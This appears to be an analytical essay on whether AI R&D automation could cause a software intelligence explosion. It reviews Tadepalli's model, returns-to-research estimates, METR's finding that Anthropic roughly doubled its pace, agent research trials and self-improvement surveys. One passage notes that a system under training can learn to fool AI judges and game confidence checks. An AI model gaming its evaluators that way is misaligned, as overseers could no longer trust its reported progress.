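Economic models of a software intelligence explosion have usually started from full automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, asks what would happen once AI could do all of AI research and development. Tadepalli drops that premise and splits research into tasks:

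1. AI can do some share of the tasks, called capability. Only people can do the rest.
2. On the tasks AI can do, each unit of computing yields a certain amount of research, called efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by the amount of computing gives the supply of AI labour, measured in human researchers.
3. Tasks are complements, so plenty of output on some can't fully make up for too little on others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. At σ = 0 it can't at all, and the slowest task sets the pace. (Burtsev uses the same letter for something else, research getting harder.)
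4. When the level of AI technology, A, rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%.
5. The number of people and computers stays the same. As before, β reflects ideas getting harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is that returns to research (r) exceed 1, which rules out a shortage of AI labour. Suppose AI learned to do more and more research tasks but never became more efficient. The same computers would have to cover more tasks, so each task would get less of their time. The existing people and computers would limit total research, and progress would slow as ideas kept getting harder to find.

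The second condition is that a shortage of people must not hold back research. Suppose AI kept getting cheaper at the tasks it could already do but learned new ones only slowly. Coding might become almost free while people still chose every experiment, and those people would then limit how fast research could go. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

The second condition follows from a limit on research output. Even with unlimited AI labour, L people can support at most L/(human-only share)^(1/(1−σ)) units of research. The human-only share is A^(−μ), so this limit is proportional to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The growth rate of A is therefore at most proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β), which rises with A only if λμ is greater than (1 − σ)β.

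In this model AI never does all of the research. The human-only share can keep halving forever, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, and progress can still accelerate if the share shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude from indirect evidence that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

This helps the case for an early growth milestone less than it might seem to. The acceleration lasts only while the human-only share of the work keeps shrinking, so AI eventually has to learn nearly everything that researchers do. A single essential skill that AI never learned would eventually end the acceleration, however small its share of the work. But the model doesn't require AI to learn anything outside AI research.

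### A bottleneck in numbers

The table below shows the output given by Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61, the value used in the main calculation. An output of 1 is what the human researchers would produce without any AI.

| AI labour compared with human researchers | Output with 50% of tasks human-only | Output with 10% of tasks human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
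| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

If people must do half of the tasks, adding AI labour soon brings little gain. Increasing AI labour from ten times human labour to an unlimited amount raises output only from 4.3 to 5.9. Greater capability also doesn't help without enough AI labour. If AI labour only equals human labour, cutting the human-only share of tasks from 50% to 10% leaves output at 2.0, because there is too little AI labour to take advantage of the change. When AI labour is plentiful, the same cut raises the ceiling on output about 62-fold.

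The ceilings depend heavily on σ. At σ = 0 they would be 2 and 10, as in the earlier calculation where AI did its share of the research instantly. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, they would be about 59 and 760,000. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, and Tadepalli borrowed 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. So if people always had to do a tenth of the research, that might limit the speedup from AI to tenfold or hardly limit it at all.

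### What recent progress implies

To test whether the two conditions hold, Tadepalli expresses each as a ratio that must be above 1. Efficiency returns are the same quantity as r. Capability returns measure how many times the ceiling imposed by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

The returns to research on AI efficiency are estimated at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate compares AI efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which has grown roughly 2.5-fold each year, with research staff at leading companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold each year. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. In one, the computing needed to train a model of fixed quality halves every 8.4 months. In another, which counts only improvements that help models of any size, efficiency rose just 2.6-fold over 11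 years.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

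To estimate how much more research AI can do as its horizon grows, we need to know how much of the work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that the longer tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the remaining work. Fitted to the tasks that METR timed people on, this distribution implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If the horizon rises from four hours to eight and then to 16, the work left for people falls to 40% and then to 16% of what it was. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing.

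The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both the capability and efficiency conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

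On these figures, the loop is more likely to fail because AI labour doesn't get cheaper fast enough than because AI is missing research skills. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The headline estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is weaker than it looks, though. The median across the draws was only 2.01. Only 15 of the tasks in the main fit take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. When the fit includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work.

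The calculation also assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard, and therefore that AI that can handle longer coding tasks gets better at choosing what to study. More data of the same kind wouldn't test this assumption, because METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear goal and little outside context. If choosing is hard for another reason, the horizon could keep growing while people still made all the choices.

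Even if the headline figures are right, progress would speed up only modestly at first. Suppose people initially have to do half the tasks and there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. Under Tadepalli's formulas, progress is at most 2.3 times as fast once the human-only share falls to 10%, and the fall from 10% to 1% adds only about another quarter. If efficiency returns were 0.9 instead of 1.07, the pace could still nearly double in the first stage before it started to fall.

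### Computing for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing needed to run AI researchers, but a laboratory also needs computing to train new models and test ideas. The calculation therefore shows whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if nothing else ran short. Considering this omission alone, the 49% is more likely to be too high than too low.

If research effort includes the computing used for experiments as well as staff, it has grown about 3.2-fold each year instead of 2.4-fold. The same efficiency gains then took more effort, and a rough adjustment for this lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold. Tadepalli gives the 3.2-fold rate only as the upper end of a range.

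It isn't clear whether the computing needed for experiments would hold back AI researchers. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis. Computing and staff could easily replace each other when they counted all research computing, but neither could replace the other at all when they measured computing relative to the size of the largest experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, but they don't know whether that is the case. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same computers could support more of them.

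However, Tadepalli's model may understate the chance of an explosion in one respect. It would treat AI that chose research directions better than the best human scientists as only more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Such taste would be especially valuable if computing power for experiments were scarce, because a laboratory that can run only a few experiments has to choose them well.

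### Questions without an answer key

No program can score whether someone chose a good experiment, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. This is the test Salvaggio described, based on unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers had worked on the same questions for months, and they graded what the agents wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

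One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data of a kind it can't handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors for experiments, and web access.

The engineering went better than most collaborators expected. Before the test, nine of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, though people did step in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the authors had started with. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

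The agents followed up poorly on their first ideas, testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and giving up on them too soon. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110. It argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

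AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts and never recommended accepting the final papers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Recognising bad research may therefore be easier for AI than doing good research. If so, companies could use AI reviews to train better AI researchers, and the share of the work that only humans can do would keep shrinking. But since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

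Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, also discloses that some of its members are known for thinking that imminent runaway self-improvement is unlikely. But the result isn't just an artefact of one model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw mostly the same failures, although this agent did find a real dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

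Opus 4.8 did worse when tested without extended reasoning. Since more reasoning helped, these failures may not last. For now, they suggest that AI can do the engineering part of research, but that there is still much open-ended work only humans can do.

How much this matters depends on how AI companies make progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that progress depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a well-defined score. If most of it comes from improving scores, an agent that can't write a good conference paper could still speed it up enormously.

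### Progress that a program can check

Published research on self-improvement shows a similar divide. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they aren't. They rank the available checks by reliability:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a false proof.
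- Running a program and testing it is reliable but can miss errors.
- AI judges are only as good as their own understanding, and the system under training can learn to fool them.
- A model's confidence in its own answer is the cheapest check and the easiest to game.

Systems with better checks tend to show stronger self-improvement, which the survey describes as "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. In one experiment it covers, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models ended up rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart their progress.

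AI already contributes to AI research where results can be checked reliably. Google's AlphaEvolve writes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and schedule work in data centres. A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks running the later stages of a language model's training with no person involved. It chose data, launched training runs and decided which changes to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. It also detected that its internal test had stopped predicting the outside score, and changed its search in response. But people had set the goal and the range of changes it could try.

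AI is less reliable at judging goals. In a test with 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models consistently overestimated how sound the proposals were. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish judging a proposed direction from coming up with one and from noticing that a question is no longer worth asking. Better checks could help AI judge proposals, but Chen, Wang and Qu found no benchmark for whether AI notices that its goal is no longer worth pursuing.

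The survey can't show that self-improvement is impossible without reliable checks. Chen, Wang and Qu sorted the papers mostly by keywords in titles and abstracts. They also suggest that researchers prefer code and mathematics partly because experiments there are quick and easy to publish. Companies do the most advanced work and publish only some of it.

Even in fields where results can be checked, a system that has improved itself hasn't necessarily become better at improving. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim that the improvement procedure itself got better. A fair test would apply the earlier and later procedures to the same starting system with the same budget and compare the results, but only four of the 26 did this. A better final system is much weaker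 evidence, because a procedure that never changes can also produce one. Published studies therefore provide little evidence on whether gains in AI lead to larger gains, which the growth milestone requires.

Of Tadepalli's two conditions, efficiency is the tighter constraint, but much of the work on it suits today's AI because a program can check whether a model reaches the same score with fewer resources. The capability condition looked more likely to hold in the calibration, but it requires AI to take over the kind of open-ended work at which the agents failed. AI could therefore speed up its own progress for a while even with mediocre research judgement.

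To sustain that acceleration, AI would have to acquire the missing judgement. It might learn this only for machine learning, from the results of millions of experiments, and still be poor at designing a clinical trial or running a school. But many professions, like research, require people to choose goals, interpret ambiguous feedback and abandon plans that aren't working. If AI learned to do this well in research, it might soon be trained to do it elsewhere. Human-level generality would then follow shortly after the growth milestone.

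## How strong the feedback loop is now

AI now helps with enough of the research at leading companies that forecasters can try to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. To do this, they need the reproduction number, R, which compares how much a gain in AI speeds up research with how much harder the research becomes as AI improves. Two calculations from September 2026 imply an R of about 0.6 and an R between 0.1 and 0.2, both below the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining loop. Some older estimates are above 1, but they describe a future in which AI does all of the research. METR's November study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, which is compatible with an R above or below 1.

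### If AI did all of the research

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson of Forethought estimated the returns to research (r), which must be above 1 for fully automated research to accelerate. They did this by comparing how fast AI software becomes more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grows.

The easiest way to measure efficiency is to track how much computing an AI needs for a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson found very different rates in different fields:

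| What researchers measured | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 16 months |
| Running image-recognition systems | 15 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 or 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Running language models | 3.6 months |

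They gave most weight to language models and settled on six months. They considered eight months too slow because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, one of which can be worth five times as much computing in a particular field. They considered 3.6 months too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Efficiency had probably grown faster than that number, so they concluded r is likely above 1.

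That conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. The table below shows what r would be at those growth rates.

| Efficiency doubles every | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 14 months | 0.86 | 0.54 |

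If effort triples each year, whether r is above the threshold depends on using six months or eight. This uncertainty is about as large as in Tadepalli's simulation, where 49% of the draws led to sustained acceleration.

Eth and Davidson's estimate of software progress may be too low because it measures efficiency and leaves out new abilities, which they suspect matter more. For example, teaching language models to follow instructions made them far more useful without making them cheaper to run. Counting such gains would raise r, though nobody knows by how much.

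The main objection to their estimate is that research needs computers as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grew at that rate, r would be about 1.2 if efficiency doubled every six months and 0.9 if it doubled every eight months.

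Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, and could also shorten the months-long training of each new generation of AI. This is only partly convincing, because a company that doubles its training efficiency can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but can't get the full benefit of both.

### An estimate for September 2026

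Since r describes research without people, it can't show how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the present strength by multiplying three quantities:

1. The returns to research, r. They set this to 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
2. The rise in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for AI capability.
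3. The number of points that better software adds to the ECI. On their figures, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

With r at 1, research output has to double for each doubling of efficiency, or progress slows. The 4.5 points therefore have to double research output, or raise it by about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the increase at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research output by only about 50%, and R is about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

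This result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The estimates they list for leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how the result changes when only this rate varies.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point | R if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.6 |
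| 3.5-fold | 14% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.2 |

The tenfold estimate covers every stage of building a model, while the lowest estimate covers only the first stage of training. A forecaster who accepted the tenfold estimate would have to conclude that the loop had already passed the threshold.

Their estimate of r also assumes that software has been improving at a steady rate. If AI has started to speed up research, that assumption fails, and the formula becomes less reliable just when people most want to use it.

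The 9% is the weakest number. It comes from engineers comparing their work with AI to their work without it, whereas the formula needs the effect of replacing one AI with a slightly better one. Cunningham and colleagues also outline a method that doesn't use self-reports. Research on the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. How much that helps depends on the share of its research budget a company spends on running them, assuming it divides the budget sensibly.

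If that share is a tenth, one point raises research output by only 1.5 to 3%, and R is between 0.1 and 0.2. To bring R up to 1, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but it is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

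### Naam's lower estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Since the threshold is 1, his claim puts R between about 0.1 and 0.2, the same range as in the example where a tenth of the budget is spent on running AI. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

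Part of Naam's case is that real AI research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI has published how often its models completed internal research tasks without help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The models succeeded on 86% of the tasks that would take less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes.

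Models can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the length of task a model can do doubles with every five additional ECI points, which implies about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 16 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own research. Naam accepts that the tasks differ but doesn't think this can explain such a large gap.

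Even AI with a short horizon can strengthen the feedback loop, because it can speed up research a lot if someone checks its work. Suppose a researcher gives AI a long series of 15-minute tasks, spends one minute checking each result, and redoes the 14% that fail. Each task then takes the researcher about three minutes on average instead of 15, so the work goes nearly five times as fast.

R depends on how much faster research gets as models improve, and on this point another detail in OpenAI's data gives Naam's argument more support. The results for July were similar to the average for January through July. If better models did no more research unaided than the ones they replaced, the gain per ECI point must be small. But researchers may have given better models harder tasks of the same length, in which case the success rate would stay flat even as AI became more useful.

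If the other figures from Cunningham and colleagues are right, Naam's range for R of 0.1 to 0.2 implies that ten more ECI points would raise research output by only about 17 to 36%, a prediction forecasters can check. By Epoch AI's rule, the same gain would quadruple the length of task a model can do. Such a small effect on research output is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic two months later, unless much of the speedup there came from running far more AI rather than better AI.

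### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. The newsletter thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

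Most of the METR staff involved came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. They based this judgement on all the evidence they saw, and some of the team disagreed.

The better-known figure of 1.9 has a narrower basis, since it comes only from scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other ways of analysing those scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

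Unreleased models account for some of the acceleration. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. People who see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

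METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress relies on growing computing power, so one would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs (German translation in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start to expand its training computing faster. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026.

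That 80% is very uncertain. The analysis dates the acceleration from October 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If those causes started the acceleration, AI's contribution has had less than a year to affect the scores.

The assessment may overstate the acceleration for other reasons. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and growth in AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world impact. METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, so it isn't confident in this finding.

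All of this is hard to check because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's full report of about 100 pages. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the verdict without the evidence. thezvi suspects that the full report makes a stronger case than the public one, and wants the US Congress to demand a copy. That suspicion may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very unsure which are correct.

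Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication. He agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, making the risks worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

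Anthropic's earlier public statements are a reason to want outside checks. In a public risk report in August, the company put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

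### What companies and their staff report

AI companies also publish their own measures, mostly of how much work AI does. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from the data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

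Naam also points out that in Anthropic's data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the research tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Neither number measures the strength of the loop. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, more participation by AI doesn't demonstrate that improvements in one cycle lead to further improvements in the next. Claude might lead a quarter of the work and save little time because the rest limits the speed of research. It might also double that speed by helping everyone, without leading any of the work.

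OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 15-minute horizon in OpenAI's own data, which is how long a task can be if AI has to succeed 80% of the time without help. OpenAI's next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028, would be more informative about the loop, especially if the company reported how much computing the AI needed to match a human researcher.

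Code output has grown even faster than AI's share of the work. Anthropic reported that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used standard economic models to estimate what an eightfold rise in merged code implies for research. In every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce.

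Kwa assumes that each line is as good and concise as the code people wrote before 2025. This is a big assumption, because AI can easily produce long-winded code. If half of the lines were padding, output would have risen only fourfold. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

The highest estimates come from staff surveys. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

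METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how poorly people estimate such things. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) also noted that gains in speed and value can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would otherwise have taken far longer, but without AI might never have thought it worth building.

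The 12-fold and twofold figures could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the company as a whole would work about twice as fast. The rise in self-reports from one model to the next may be more informative than the size of any one report, since the same biases probably affect each poll. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed other surveys and similarly found the magnitudes hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

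### How a weak loop can double the pace

A subcritical loop can double the pace of progress, as long as the company keeps adding other inputs. Suppose r is 1, and the research effort that staff and chips provide triples every year. Without any help from AI, software efficiency also triples every year. If there is also a loop with an R of 0.5, each gain in efficiency provides half of the extra research effort needed to keep up the pace. Staff and chips have to provide only the other half, so the same growth in their numbers supports twice the pace. Efficiency then triples every six months, which is ninefold growth a year.

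In general, the pace settles at 1/(1 − R) times what it would be without feedback, the same formula as for neutrons in a subcritical pile. An R of 0.2 makes progress 25% faster, and an R of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. In both cases progress then stops accelerating. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would start to slow.

This formula allows a rough guess at R for Anthropic. The ECI rises with both training compute and better software. METR found that growth in training compute hadn't sped up, so the acceleration must have come almost entirely from software. Cunningham and colleagues cite industry-wide estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold. At those rates, software has to improve about three times as fast as before for the ECI to rise 1.9 times as fast.

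If Anthropic's pace has settled and AI caused all of the acceleration, R is about 0.67. If AI caused 80% of it, as METR guesses, R is about 0.55. These values are close to the 0.6 from the September calculation, partly because both calculations use the same rough figures for the industry. If Anthropic's pace is still rising, R could be much higher, even above 1.

R could also be lower, because some of AI's contribution may come from using more of it. A company that runs 100 times as many AI researchers as six months ago will probably make faster progress even if its models haven't improved. But it can do this only once, because when AI researchers already use 10% of its computing, their share can grow at most tenfold. In that case AI does cause the acceleration, as METR says, but we can infer little from it about the effect of the next improvement in AI.

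Anthropic could afford such an expansion. Todd (2026) estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue was growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. If better models bring in more money from customers, and that money pays for more computing, this is also a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues include it in a wider version of their model, where it could take progress over the threshold even if the software loop alone fell short. They expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

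A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on its chips. AI is good at improving these because their speed is easy to measure. But if kernels now use 50% of what the chips can do, perfect ones would only double the speed. A company's progress could accelerate sharply as its kernels rapidly improved, then lose most of that acceleration when there was no room left to improve them.

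### A measurement that would show it

To find out whether the loop sustains itself, researchers need to know how much further improvement a given improvement in AI brings when staff and computers stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimating this number, and tracking over time when it might pass 1, is arguably the most important empirical task in the debate.

The hardest part is measuring how much a better model speeds up research. They propose a randomised trial. For example, a company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model five ECI points behind, and give both the same computing power for experiments. On their central figures, the teams with the newer model would have to produce a little more than twice as much research as the others for R to reach 1. If each point adds 9% to research output, they would produce about one and a half times as much.

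A trial like this would be slow and expensive. Research ideas can take months to produce results, and companies would be reluctant to withhold their best model from some staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would show how badly a shortage of computing would limit AI researchers, though these self-reports may be no more reliable than the Slack polls.

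The result would also have to hold for more than one generation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a gain as recursive only if AI helps to build a system that then needs less work for a similar step forward, or gets further with the same resources. It counts self-improvement as recursive only if such gains continue across a sequence of systems. The paper points out that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, for instance because more contributors work in parallel or share their results. Giving successive models the same research problem and the same budget could separate these cases.

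Companies could also use the records they already keep of software efficiency and research inputs to help tell whether R is above 1. If the pace of efficiency gains kept rising for several model generations while inputs grew no faster than before, R would probably be above 1. If the pace levelled off at two or three times the old rate, R would be below 1.

Anthropic gave METR much of this information, including historical efficiency gains, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents. Anthropic could let METR publish a range for R without the underlying data. Because R is a single ratio, the range would reveal far less about what drives the speedup than the evidence Anthropic redacted, and it would be more useful than the 1.9 figure for forecasting what comes next.

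## Whether a loop in software would transform the rest of the world

Even if Anthropic published an R of 3, a forecaster would learn only that research inside one company was about to accelerate. The growth threshold marks transformative AI only if that acceleration then changes farms, hospitals and building sites.

### From software to chip factories

The loop discussed so far runs in software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds two more, which run through the hardware that AI needs:

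- In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, creates training data and gets more out of finished models. The next model is then better at all of this.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. The same factories then turn out better chips, and developers use these to train better AI.
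- In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. More chips lead to better AI, which designs better robots.

The second loop already exists in a weak form, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, better chips power better chip design tools.

Forethought expects AI to take over AI research first, then chip research, then chip production. Chip research is harder to automate than AI research because chip researchers often learn through apprenticeship and have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

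Each loop would keep running after the next one started, so three kinds of intelligence explosion are possible. The estimates in the table are Forethought's and are very rough. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software.

| Kind of explosion | Work that AI has taken over | Slowest step in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
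|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | 10^12 |
| AI technology | AI and chip research | Making a stock of new chips (many months) | 75% | 10^18 |
| Full stack | All of the above, plus chip production | Building factories (years) | 90% | 10^23 |

The full-stack explosion has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This puts the loop right at the threshold even if the robots never improve, and slightly better robots would push it over. Scarce raw materials could pull it back below. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Forethought expects a lower return in future because AI would provide the thinking but not the laboratories. None of these odds account for regulation or war.

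A forecaster choosing between these milestones has to trade early warning against certainty. A full-stack explosion would almost certainly transform the economy, but it would come late, like Cotra's self-sufficient AI, because robots would already be running mines and building factories. A software explosion could start much sooner, but it could also run inside a few data centres while nothing else changed. It would also need cooperation from fewer people, any of whom could refuse or delay. Forethought thinks a single company might control a software explosion, whereas a full-stack one would involve mining, construction and energy firms in many countries, possibly including China and the Gulf states.

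### How long each round takes

The delays in these loops affect more than the starting date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes two kinds of explosive growth that economic models tend to conflate. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit. Singular growth is a special case in which the rate rises so quickly that the quantity would reach infinity by a definite date.

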